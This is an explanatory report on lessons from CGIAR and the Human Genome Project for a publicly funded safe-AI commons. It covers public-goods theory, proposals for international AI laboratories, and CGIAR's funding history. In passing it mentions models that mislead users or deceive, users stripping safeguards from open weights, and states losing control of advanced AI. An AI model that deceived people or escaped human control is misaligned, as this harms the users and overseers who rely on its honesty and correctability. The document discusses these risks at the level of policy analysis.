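# Lessons from International Public Research Consortia for Building Safe AI as a Commons

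## What a public research consortium is and what a safe AI commons would contain

A public research consortium is a group of research bodies, usually in several countries, that share a research programme and get most of their money from governments and foundations. Such consortia have bred crops, built particle accelerators and sequenced the human genome. Members usually publish their findings, so people who did not fund the work can use them too.

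Some researchers and politicians want governments to do the same for artificial intelligence by jointly funding an institution that develops AI with safety as its main purpose and shares the results freely. Much of its work would be safety research, which means making AI systems reliable, faithful to what people intend and hard to misuse, and finding ways to test for these qualities. At present, private companies build nearly all of the most capable models and decide how much of their safety work to publish. Nobody has yet run a public AI consortium on the proposed scale, so the best evidence on how one would fare comes from other fields. CGIAR, a network of crop research centres, has shared its plant varieties since 1971. The Human Genome Project published the sequence of human DNA while a company, Celera, was trying to sequence it first.

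### Public goods and commons

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing. If a town installs dimmer street lamps, everyone nearby gets a better view of a meteor shower, whether or not they helped pay for the lamps. A global public good meets both conditions for people in all countries.

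Markets supply too little of such goods, and wheat is an example. A breeder may spend ten years developing a wheat that resists a new disease, but seed saved from the harvest grows into nearly the same plant. A farmer who buys one bag can therefore sow part of the harvest the next year and give some to the neighbours. The breeder earns money only on the first bag, unless the law gives breeders rights over saved seed and someone enforces it. A company will prefer to breed hybrid maize, because its saved seed yields poorly and farmers have to buy new seed every year. The new wheat may attract no investors even if its value to farmers would be many times the cost of developing it.

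A national government can tax everyone to pay for a public good, such as a breeder's work. No world government exists to do this for global public goods, so each country can wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Meeting Global Challenges* (2006) adds two other obstacles: governments dislike binding themselves, and they often disagree about what is good. For example, some countries might gain from a warmer climate, at least for a while.

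A commons is a resource that a community shares under agreed rules of access, upkeep and use. The usual example is a fishery. Fish fail one of the two tests for a public good, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. Without rules, each boat owner keeps all of an extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so owners fish too much. Licences or village rules can prevent this in coastal waters, but it is much harder to prevent on the high seas. Barrett describes a treaty on Atlantic tuna whose roughly 35 members found that the better they protected the stock, the more reason outsiders had to come and fish it.

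A genome sequence can't be used up the way a fishery can, so a commons made of knowledge needs rules for other purposes, such as deciding who pays to keep a database running or whether a company may patent a slight improvement to a shared result. An institution is needed to keep knowledge freely available after it is published.

Cost is another reason to form a consortium. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, exists under a 1953 treaty, and its member governments fund it jointly. No company could sell the discovery of a new particle for what an accelerator costs, and Barrett thinks building one alone would probably not have been worth the cost to any single country.

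### Best-shot, weakest-link and summed-effort goods

Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine, and this largely determines who has to pay and who has to take part. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his 1983 article, distinguishes three cases. The usual assumption is that the amount of the good a community gets is the sum of its members' contributions. For a weakest-link good, it is the smallest contribution, and for a best-shot good, it is the largest. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) devotes a chapter to each case and applies them to states.

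Discoveries belong to the best-shot case. Suppose that a new vaccine would cost $40 million to develop and would be worth $50 million, $20 million, $20 million and $10 million to four countries. The country that stands to gain $50 million could pay the whole cost and still come out $10 million ahead, and the other three would benefit for nothing. The polio vaccines were developed in roughly this way. The March of Dimes, a private American foundation, paid for the research for the sake of Americans, and the whole world has used the results. An asteroid heading for Earth would be an extreme example. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that a single country would have enough reason to deflect it alone.

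If the vaccine instead costs 80 million, it is still worth having because the four countries' benefits add up to 100 million, but no country will pay for it alone. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, paying 40, 16, 16 and 8 million, all four come out ahead. This is the situation in which a consortium is worthwhile, and Barrett puts the big physics projects in this category. Vaccines against tropical diseases are a harder case because the countries that would gain most can't afford the research and the rich ones would gain little.

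Even the cheap vaccine might not get developed. If two countries each stood to gain 50 million, each could sensibly wait for the other to spend the 40 million needed to develop it. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) makes this point in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, cautioning against easy optimism about best-shot goods because leaders would rather have another capable country pay.

Concentrating funding in one laboratory raises the level of a pure best-shot good, because only the largest single effort counts. If three laboratories each put in 10 units of effort, the good reaches level 10, while one laboratory with all 30 units would bring it to level 30. But this formula leaves out that nobody knows beforehand which line of research will succeed, so several attempts can be worth more than one big one.

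Protection against an infectious disease can be a weakest-link good. If four countries guard against the disease with efforts of 9, 9, 9 and 2, all four get protection of 2, because the disease survives in the least prepared country and spreads from there. Another unit of effort raises everyone's protection to 3 if it is spent in that country, but adds nothing if it is spent in any of the others. So every country must take part, and rich countries have good reason to pay for poor ones.

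The eradication of smallpox is the great success of this kind. By the estimates Barrett cites, foreign donors gave about 100 million dollars over about ten years, and the world has since saved about 1.35 billion dollars a year. Most of the savings went to poor countries, but rich countries also saved because they could stop vaccinating. The countries that still had the disease paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home. A vote of the World Health Assembly obliged governments to provide about a third of the foreign money, and the rest, which was voluntary, came in slowly. If donors were slow to fund a program with such a high return, a consortium with a less obvious return should expect more difficulty raising money.

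Summed-effort goods are the hardest to provide. Suppose that cutting one unit of pollution costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of four countries, itself included. If all four make one cut, each gains 8, pays 5 and ends up 3 ahead. But a country that leaves the cuts to the other three gains 6 and pays nothing. Each country therefore does better by holding back, whatever the others do, and if they all hold back, none of them gains anything. Providing these goods requires most of the large contributors to take part and pay their share, with some way of holding them to it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer managed this with trade restrictions on countries that stayed out and payments to poorer countries that joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no effective means of enforcement.

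One problem can involve more than one type of public good. Finding the polio vaccines was a best-shot task, and one country did it. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link task. The campaign that began in 1988 had cut paralytic cases from more than 350,000 a year to about 1,900 by 2003, but it still missed its target of reaching zero by about 2005. A research consortium is well suited to making the discovery, but its members may have very little power over what happens afterwards.

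### CGIAR and the Human Genome Project

CGIAR began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. Its backers included the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations, the World Bank, two United Nations agencies and several donor governments. They wanted to repeat, with other crops and in other countries, the jump in harvests that new wheat and rice varieties had just brought to Mexico, India and the Philippines. CGIAR started with four research centres, in Mexico, the Philippines, Colombia and Nigeria. It had eighteen by the early 1990s and now lists thirteen. It works in more than 70 countries and had over 9,000 scientists and other staff in 2023. Its best-known products are crop varieties, which individual countries' public crop institutes adapt to local conditions and release to farmers. Sagasti and Timmer (2008), in *An Approach to the CGIAR as a Provider of International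 Public Goods*, also count as public goods services such as the gene banks, which store seeds of the world's crops, and the standing ability to organise research when a new problem arises. They warn that making research results available is not enough, because somebody has to adapt them, train people and give advice, and most of that work lies outside CGIAR's control.

The Human Genome Project started in October 1990, when the US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. They allowed 15 years and about 3 billion dollars. The project became international, with twenty sequencing centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for much of the British part. The centres published a draft in February 2001 and declared the sequence finished in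 April 2003, two years early. The methods of the time could not read about 8 per cent of the genome, and other scientists filled in the last of it only in 2022. The project produced a single reference sequence in public databases, free to anyone. From 1998 it had a rival, Celera, and the public centres sped up their plans.

CGIAR and the Human Genome Project are useful to compare because they succeeded at different things. CGIAR has lasted 55 years on donations, and its work never ends because pests evolve and climates shift. The genome project had a defined endpoint and reached it while competing with a private company. An AI consortium would probably have to keep its donors for decades and also work as fast as private companies.

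Lessons from these two organisations have two limits. First, both are well-known successes, so they can show how a consortium succeeds but reveal little about how often consortia fail. Second, neither had to worry much that sharing its main products, such as wheat varieties, with everyone would endanger people, whereas an AI institution would have to consider that risk for almost everything it made.

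### Three things a safe AI commons could be

People can mean very different things by "safe AI as a commons", and these differences affect cost, risk and how much we can learn from the two precedents.

The most modest version is a shared stock of safety resources: research on why models mislead their users, sets of test cases, software for inspecting the inside of a model, and procedures for reporting accidents. These come close to being a pure public good, since one laboratory's use of a published method doesn't stop others from using it. They do need upkeep, because a test loses its value once developers have trained their models on the answers, and somebody has to keep writing new ones. This version is the closest of the three to what the genome project made, and an institution could produce much of it without training a giant model of its own.

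A more ambitious version is a safe model with open weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and if the institution publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Similarly, a farmer who has seed of a new variety can replant it, cross it with others and pass it on without asking the breeder. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running them takes computers, which people have to compete for. Once the weights are published, the institution can't take the model back, even if its members vote to do so, and a user could remove the safeguards and turn it into an unsafe model.

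The remaining version is a publicly governed model with closed weights and shared use. The institution would train the model, keep the weights on guarded computers and let people use it over a network, on terms set by the member governments. It could cut off a user who was planning an attack. This is not a public good in the economic sense, because the institution can exclude people and because one user's computing time is unavailable to others. It is closer to a licensed fishery, or to a particle accelerator whose staff divide its hours among visiting physicists. The members would have to agree on who gets access and how much, and keep paying for as long as anyone used the model.

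The lessons of CGIAR and the genome project apply directly to the shared knowledge and fairly well to the open model. They apply much less to the closed model, because neither consortium restricted access to its main product.

### Where AI safety fits the theory and where it does not

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) applied these concepts to AI. Its sixteen authors work at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University in Beijing and other institutions, and they say that not all of them agree with every point. The paper does not recommend a policy. It supports the public-good view with the familiar market argument that a company does too little to make its AI safe because it pays the whole cost and captures only part of the benefit.

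They give an AI safety example for each type of good. Common standards for assessing safety would be a summed effort and would need wide participation, since developers might otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic monitoring would be a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built in any country could harm the rest. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system will behave in a certain way, would be a best-shot good that everyone could then use.

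The paper suggests this sorting but does not test it. The sorting also overlooks the problem that polio illustrates. One laboratory could discover a reliable way to detect deception in a model, but the developers who didn't apply it would limit how much it protected people. A consortium that treated safety purely as a best-shot good could therefore do excellent research that had little effect.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is poor in places. They see the entanglement of safety and capability as a fundamental challenge. Research into how a model works internally may make the model easier both to oversee and to improve, so a government that shared the research could strengthen a rival. They think some safety work can be separated fairly cleanly from capability work, such as testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms, but other work cannot, including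 much of the technical research on getting models to do what people intend. Safety research also requires computing power, money and specialists, which are unavailable to others while one project is using them, even if the resulting knowledge is free to all.

Other difficulties are political. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that build advanced AI may find it easier to avoid their own responsibility. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will delay their use of AI, much as they feared that emissions limits would hold back their industry.

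Blomquist and colleagues set out seven candidates for the good that would be provided, ranging from technical safety and a "safety knowledge commons" to human agency, meaning people's ability to make meaningful choices of their own. The broader candidates face an objection that Anomaly raised against Barrett, who had counted the protection of human rights as a global public good. Public goods theory works for things that practically everyone wants, such as the end of smallpox, but works badly for things that people ought to want according to some moral view. Governments could probably agree that an AI system should not help a stranger make a virus. A jointly owned model would also have to respond in some way to questions about politics, and governments would find it much harder to agree on how.

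Finally, the paper suggests that calling safety a public good could discourage companies from investing in it, if others expect them to bear the costs and then give the results away. This is a reasonable worry about asking firms to share, but it applies less to a consortium, where taxpayers have already paid for the work. A company might still cut its own safety research if it expected the public laboratory to do it.

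## Proposals for publicly funded international AI laboratories

Many people who want a public AI laboratory call for a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for very different designs. In the mildest, a laboratory publishes safety research and companies carry on as before. In the most drastic, a treaty allows only the consortium to train advanced models. How a design treats private developers is a good guide to the rest of it, because this largely determines how many governments have to agree and how much each has to give up.

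### A safety laboratory alongside the companies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that would disrupt AI companies least. The paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or universities. Their AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together in one institution, with a great deal of computing power, to do safety research. It would study frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, but would not have to train them because it would get access through agreements with the companies.

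The members would share the cost. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the Project. They think many other countries would have to join later for its findings to influence developers everywhere. Anyone could use the safety findings. Members might own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

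The Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies. Someone who leaves a company loses daily contact with the systems that most need study, and the company loses expertise it needs in-house. Joint posts could ease this. Access to the models is a harder problem. A researcher who has a model's weights can copy them, and one who can only send it questions can still train an imitation on its answers, so companies have good commercial reasons to refuse access. Ho and colleagues reply that outsiders can do much of the testing by sending queries, and that research on a model's internal workings needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. But a method that works on an old model may fail on a new one, and the Project would need the company's permission to check.

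### Public models for people the market serves badly

Ho and colleagues also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative to widen access to advanced AI. Companies may have little reason to make AI work well in languages that few rich customers speak, or to sell it at prices poor countries can afford. The Collaborative would use pooled money from member states and development programmes to buy suitable systems from the leading companies or develop its own. The proposal draws partly on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries.

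A more speculative version would use the Collaborative to support international rules. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting strict regulation, and the staff could use its systems to repair security holes in critical infrastructure. Systems capable of such repairs would be dangerous if they leaked, so the members would have to guard the weights and might have to exclude some countries. The ordinary version is limited because access does little for people who lack good internet service, training or local firms that can build on the technology. Sagasti and Timmer gave a similar warning about CGIAR's crop research. The remedies are expensive, and Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development projects would.

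Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, calls for publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Researchers could use it free for everyday work and apply for larger allotments, such as a team of AI agents to work on one problem. OpenAI had just announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, amid a controversy over how it had obtained the result. Koukoulopoulos worries that a few companies will own the best research tools. Scientists type unpublished ideas and confidential data into these tools and need to know that nobody else's system will reuse them. Companies gain from quick and spectacular results, whereas mathematics also needs people to check a proof, credit it properly and understand it. Julia Stadlmann, a young mathematician, spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade to a record about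 gaps between primes, and AI-assisted work overtook it within days. Some of the strongest models are unreleased, so ordinary scientists cannot buy access to the tools that a company's staff and chosen partners have.

Koukoulopoulos sees an opportunity for the project in the growing ties between the European Union and Canada, which both already spend public money on AI computing. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member. AI companies would remain as competitors. The project's aim is scientific independence, and it would advance AI safety mainly to the extent that safety researchers used it.

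The most detailed plan for a European laboratory is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It takes up an earlier call by von der Leyen for such an institution. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. These countries and private partners would pay most of an estimated 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years, and the laboratory would earn some money by licensing technology and renting out computing time.

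The laboratory proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues would do basic research on trustworthy AI, train large models, develop applications in fields such as cybersecurity, and design hardware. At least a quarter of its resources would go to the basic research, which might otherwise lose funding to projects with quicker results. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow much of the organisation from ARPA, the American agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before the laboratory's leaders and outside experts, and would then have wide freedom for five to seven years to hire, make grants and choose partners. Many programmes would run at universities and firms across Europe, but in-house teams at a secure site would do any work that could help an attacker. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept about nine in ten programmes failing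 if the successes were big enough.

The rules on access would change as the models became more capable. At first the laboratory would publish the weights. When a model seemed too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to approved firms in return for funding. At the highest level of risk, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model only over a network. The laboratory could therefore stop being an open commons as its models advanced. Petropoulos and colleagues also require it to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the first day. Countries outside the membership could use the open models but would have no assurance that the next one would be open.

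### Merging the private projects or banning them

Under all these proposals, several companies would still compete to build the most capable AI. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a December 2024 blog post by Brundage, proposes merging the leading efforts. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one project now, and it may not be the most advanced one. A single project far ahead of the others could also slow down to deal with a safety problem without losing its lead.

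The merger would have four steps. Companies and governments would first build chips and data centres so secure that nobody could steal a model's weights. They would then pool their safety work, test one another's models and consult the public on how much risk to accept. They would wait until after that to combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would share the benefits, offering limited network access to the strongest system and freer access to weaker versions, some with open weights.

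Participants could join gradually. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, then raise that to 3 per cent after a second company matched it. Contracts could also take effect only when enough others had signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead, with its closest intelligence partners and the countries that supply chips and chip-making machinery joining early. Brundage also thinks that the question of China's membership cannot wait long. To avoid concentrating power, Brundage would separate control over the AI from the place where it runs. More important decisions would need wider consent, and people chosen by lot, who have no rival project to protect, might make some of them.

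Brundage leaves open how companies would earn money from the project's inventions. This is a large gap, because a company seems unlikely to hand over its trade secrets before it knows the answer. Brundage also expects capabilities to advance faster once members pool their resources. The laboratory would then probably be the fastest AI developer in the world, and its claim to be a safety project would depend on having done the security and safety work first. Brundage admits that the steps would overlap in practice.

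A merger could also be limited to allied countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The governments and companies would share the cost of very large computing clusters in the United States. The US government would make the main decisions after informing or consulting the others. The allies would still have some leverage, because the machines that print advanced chips come from the Netherlands and a large share of the chips come from Taiwan.

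People in member countries would use the partnership's models over a network. Alternatively, licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights and guard them, much as power stations receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. The partnership would have first, and eventually perhaps exclusive, access to each new generation of chips, and others would get them once it had moved on to the next. Belfield would not ban private training, but a company that wanted to work at the frontier would in practice have to do so inside the partnership.

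Belfield ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the one for peacefulness depends heavily on how China would react to being excluded. Belfield expects China to object, and suggests that the partnership could reassure it by notifying it of large training runs and sharing redacted results of safety tests.

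*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a complete monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Countries that signed a treaty would fund one highly secure facility and ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. Cloud-computing firms would block runs above the limit, and members would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The suggested limit is 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on the market, had taken about twenty times as many, so the ban would have stopped companies from training even a model equal to it. The ban would not affect narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

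The facility would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would stop whenever it could not show that the next step was safe. All signatories would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but not necessarily the research. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for vetting what the facility releases. A method that achieves the same ability with a smaller, more controllable model might make AI safer, but someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. Because of this entanglement of safety with capability, which Blomquist and colleagues described, the laboratory with the strictest safety mandate might publish the least. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that concentration and secrecy could slow safety research too, and mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

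### How much each design would share

The designs differ in which of the three kinds of commons they would provide: shared safety resources, a model with open weights, or a closed model with shared use.

| Design | Members and funders | What it builds | Who may use it | Private developers | Kind of commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Governments, companies and civil society groups, at first mainly American and British | Safety research | Everyone, for the safety findings | Carry on and give access to their models | Shared safety resources |
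| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states, development programmes and companies | Models, bought or built, with help in using them | Member countries and people the market serves badly | Carry on as suppliers | Closed model, shared use |
| AI-assisted science | The EU and Canada as likely founders | Frontier AI for research | Academic researchers | Carry on as competitors | Shared use of a publicly run model |
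| European "CERN for AI" | EU and neighbouring states, trusted partners and some companies | Basic research, models, applications and hardware | Anyone at first, then licensees and customers as risks grow | Carry on as partners and licensees | All three, less open as models grow stronger |
| Brundage's merger | A US-led coalition of countries and companies, eventually worldwide | Security, safety research, then AI beyond human ability | Everyone, with freer access to weaker versions | The leading ones merge step by step | Mainly shared use, with some open weights |
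| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Frontier models | Users and licensed bodies in member countries | Join, or work with older chips | Closed model, shared among members |
| MAGIC | Countries that sign the treaty | Provably safe AI, with narrow scientific systems first | Signatories, who share the benefits | May not train above the limit | Closed model, with shared results |

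These plans make little use of open weights, which appear in the first stage of the European laboratory and in Brundage's weaker models. Designers are willing to share less when they plan more capable models, so a public frontier laboratory could easily end up with access rules much like those of a private one. The public would benefit from having a say over those rules, but only in the member countries.

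### CERN as a model

People who invoke CERN admire different things about it. Belfield stresses that particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of research groups, then universities, then small countries, and that CERN's members could approve each new machine after seeing how the last one had performed. Petropoulos and colleagues credit its ambitious mission and recall its founders' hope of stopping European scientists from leaving for America. Brundage likes that it is a civilian laboratory that many countries run together in the open. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as an example of control through physical concentration, since nobody can use the Large Hadron Collider without going through CERN.

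Different explanations of CERN's success support different designs for an AI laboratory. If CERN succeeded because its members shared a cost that none could bear alone, frontier AI looks like a good candidate for the same approach. But if openness was essential, a laboratory that guards its model weights and limits what its research teams share with each other would lose much of what made CERN work.

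Belfield thinks the comparison fails for a more basic reason. Rival states could do particle physics together because it had little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal, and partners might steal the technology. Belfield prefers a comparison with the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, and allies paid in three tiers, which determined how much technology each country received and how soon it got its aircraft. This shows that allies will help pay for a sensitive technology that one of them controls. Belfield points out that the programme also became notorious for running late and over budget.

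Another difference is that, on the trends Belfield describes, the partnership would have to decide on a new and more expensive cluster every one or two years. The Large Hadron Collider has been in service since 2008. Over the same period, an AI consortium would have had to get its members to agree to a higher cost at least nine times.

Koukoulopoulos notes that the European Commission has compared its AI infrastructure plans to CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues do not think its AI Factories, a set of computing centres for start-ups and researchers, deserve the comparison, because they have no targeted research strategy and their governance does not suit very capable systems. The rules in force in early 2025 also capped computing investment at 400 million euros per factory, enough for about 5,000 advanced chips, when private firms were building clusters of more than 100,000. The EU has since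 invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with up to 10 billion euros of public money and at least twice as much expected from other sources. This partly addresses the objection about scale, but the gigafactories would still need a joint research programme to resemble CERN, which is one laboratory with a common scientific purpose.

The seven designs draw on models from physics, defence, vaccines and nuclear energy, and none uses CGIAR or the Human Genome Project as its template. This is a little surprising, because both consortia gave away what they made, which most of these laboratories would find difficult. The AI Safety Project is the closest to the genome project, since its main product would be published knowledge. The success of the Frontier AI Collaborative would depend on people in poorer countries adapting what it supplied, which makes it the closest to CGIAR.

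### A laboratory or inspectors

One objection to all of these designs is that the world may not be short of research. Another laboratory will not stop a company or government that is ready to skip precautions it already knows about. A treaty might, if it provided for inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Such treaties are hard to negotiate. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiations over verification were difficult for chemical weapons and failed for biological ones. A laboratory is more attractive to governments because it brings jobs and prestige and does not oblige anyone to open a data centre to foreign officials. Governments might put their limited political effort on AI into a laboratory and treat the problem as solved.

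The objection is most damaging to MAGIC. Most of the protection it promises would come from the ban on everyone else, and countries could in principle adopt the ban without building the laboratory. Yet Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept the ban. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the obstacles that have long held back international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed such control in the Baruch Plan in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Brundage accepts that a merged project might fail in the same way, but hopes its chances are better because companies rather than military programmes have developed AI, and because advanced chips depend on very few suppliers.

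Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspections alone would not be enough. A system might become dangerous during training, so an audit of the finished model would come too late, and only close control of training would suffice. This objection applies to audits of finished models but not to inspections of data centres, which MAGIC would also need in order to enforce its own ban.

Belfield proposes both a laboratory and an inspectorate. The same paper proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check compliance with safety rules. Countries that did not comply could not import the best chips. A joint laboratory might make inspection easier, because the partners would have to tell one another when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with outsiders. This is plausible, but it assumes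 that governments have enough political will for two institutions, which is in doubt.

Rendall and colleagues offer a more modest and more convincing defence. They think that joint safety research might succeed even if the other initiatives fail, and that it would make whoever first deploys a superhuman system more likely to know how to control it. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so even rivals have reason to share solutions. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This example supports sharing more than it supports a consortium, because the United States acted alone. A consortium would still be useful where no single country would pay for the research, or where others would distrust results from one government.

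Inspectors also depend on research. They can count chips with existing methods, but they need reliable tests to judge whether a model is safe, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A laboratory that developed better tests would make a treaty easier to enforce. It would also need far less money and agreement than a merged frontier project, and so demand less of negotiators. The case for merged projects is weaker because they would need the consent of many of the same governments as a strict treaty, and funding from them as well.

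## How CGIAR is paid for

Donors fund CGIAR voluntarily, and no treaty obliges governments to contribute. Each donor decides how much to give, often a year at a time, and most decide what the centres must spend it on. Contributions grew from about $21 million in 1972 to about $1 billion in 2024, but donors now let CGIAR as a whole allocate only about 10 to 15 per cent of the money. An AI consortium funded by voluntary contributions would face the same pressure to let donors direct its spending.

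### From four centres to a club of donors

In the 1960s the Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for the four research centres that CGIAR began with. Expanding the work required government money, and the World Bank led the effort to bring governments together. At the group's first meeting, on 19 May 1971, the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, offered up to $3 million, provided this was no more than a tenth of all contributions. *The World Bank, the Grant Program, and the CGIAR*, a 1998 review by Anderson and Dalrymple, says McNamara set this ceiling so that the other donors would have to pay their share. For many years the largest donor was the American aid agency, USAID, which gave up to a quarter of the total.

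Each donor chose one or more centres and paid them directly rather than through a common fund. A Technical Advisory Committee of independent scientists reviewed each centre's plans and recommended a budget for it. Nobody could make the donors' contributions match these budgets, so a centre with an unfashionable subject could receive much less than the committee had recommended.

### The World Bank as donor of last resort

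For over twenty years the Bank used its contribution to correct this. CGIAR's secretariat, housed at the Bank, waited to see what the other donors would give, then used the Bank's money to fill gaps in the approved budgets. It aimed to keep the Bank's share of any centre's contributions to a quarter or less. USAID also took shortfalls into account, and together the two donors supplied 35 to 40 per cent of all funding. Because so much of the money followed the scientists' priorities, the damage was limited when one donor changed its mind.

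However, the arrangement gave centre directors little reason to raise money elsewhere, because the Bank gave a centre less when it did. Some centres also exploited the rules. The Bank filled funding gaps only in a centre's "core" programme, so when budgets tightened in the early 1980s, these centres relabelled some core projects as non-core. This lowered the core funding they appeared to have and entitled them to more from the Bank.

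A stabilisation fund that CGIAR set up in 1984 failed for a similar reason. Centres were supposed to return windfalls from exchange rates and inflation so that the fund could help centres that had lost money. But they reported losses more readily than gains, and by 1991 the fund had essentially run out of money.

The Bank also found it hard to leave. In 1988 David Hopper, a senior vice-president, warned that the centres sold nothing and depended entirely on donations, so the group could collapse if the Bank withdrew. The Bank's share of contributions rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 17 per cent in 1993.

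### How matching amplified donors' preferences

Contributions fell from $247 million in 1992 to $235 million in 1993, and the Bank raised its grant from $40 million to $50 million in response. It also began to distribute the money by matching, which meant adding to whatever other donors gave. From 1994 to 1996 it kept half of its grant for filling funding gaps and similar emergencies, but by 1998 it planned to distribute 73 per cent by matching. Officials had complained that filling gaps sent the most money to the centres that other donors supported least, whereas matching would reward centres for finding supporters.

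Suppose, for example, that the scientists recommend $50 million each for plant breeding and forestry. The other donors prefer forestry, so they give it $45 million and breeding $30 million. The Bank has $25 million to add. If it fills gaps, it gives $5 million to forestry and $20 million to breeding, and both reach $50 million. If it matches, it adds one dollar for every three from the other donors, and forestry ends up with $60 million and breeding with $40 million. Now suppose a donor moves $3 million from breeding to forestry. A Bank that fills gaps would offset the move and keep both at $50 million, but a Bank that matches would shift another $1 million to forestry, for a total of $4 million.

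At about the same time, CGIAR widened its "agreed research agenda." In *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), the World Bank's evaluation department explained that the agenda now included projects that donors wanted but the Technical Advisory Committee had ranked lower. This brought more money onto the official books, but the Bank now matched contributions whether or not they served common priorities. Matching could have served the scientists' priorities if it had been limited to them. Anderson and Dalrymple had already warned that less fashionable long-term work might suffer.

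### What the 2003 evaluation found

The evaluators found that earmarked funding, which CGIAR then called "restricted", rose from 36 per cent of the total in 1992 to 57 per cent in 2001. Total contributions fell by 1.8 per cent a year after inflation. Spending on research to raise farm productivity, which had the best record of reducing poverty, fell by 6.5 per cent a year, a rate that would have cut it by about 45 per cent over the nine years. Spending on policy and environmental protection grew by 3.1 per cent a year. The gene banks, which few others could replace, were also underfunded.

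It is harder to say how much of this was due to matching. The Bank provided less than 15 per cent of contributions in 1996–98, so a new rule for its share could not by itself have moved most of the money. The timing is also unclear. By Anderson and Dalrymple's count, earmarked money still made up 36 per cent of the centres' funds in 1996, two years after matching began, and the evaluators date most of the increase to after 1998.

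They also identified causes outside the Bank. Some donors' voters disliked plant breeding because they associated it with the harm they saw in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s onwards. Environmental campaigning grew after the 1992 Rio conference, and intensive farming had strained soils and water. Many governments also neglected their public crop institutes, known as national research systems, so donors asked CGIAR's centres to do local work that those institutes should have done. Matching probably reinforced a shift that would have happened anyway, and it removed the main source of money that could have offset the shift.

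The Bank's management accepted most of the recommendations and agreed that earmarking had diverted some centres from their core research. But it thought the charge that CGIAR had become "less focused" might be too sweeping, because CGIAR had taken up natural resource management 12 to 15 years earlier at the urging of several panels of outside experts, with the full support of donors and clients. The objection is fair, since the fall in breeding research reflected a partly deliberate change in priorities, but it does not answer the complaint that individual donors, rather than the scientists advising CGIAR, were now making most of the choices.

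A committee of the Bank's executive directors distinguished between types of restriction on donors' money. A donor that asks CGIAR to give priority to Africa restricts how its money can be used, but that restriction may serve the common purpose well. The worst earmarks tie scientists to a small project with its own deadline and reports.

### Three windows into one fund

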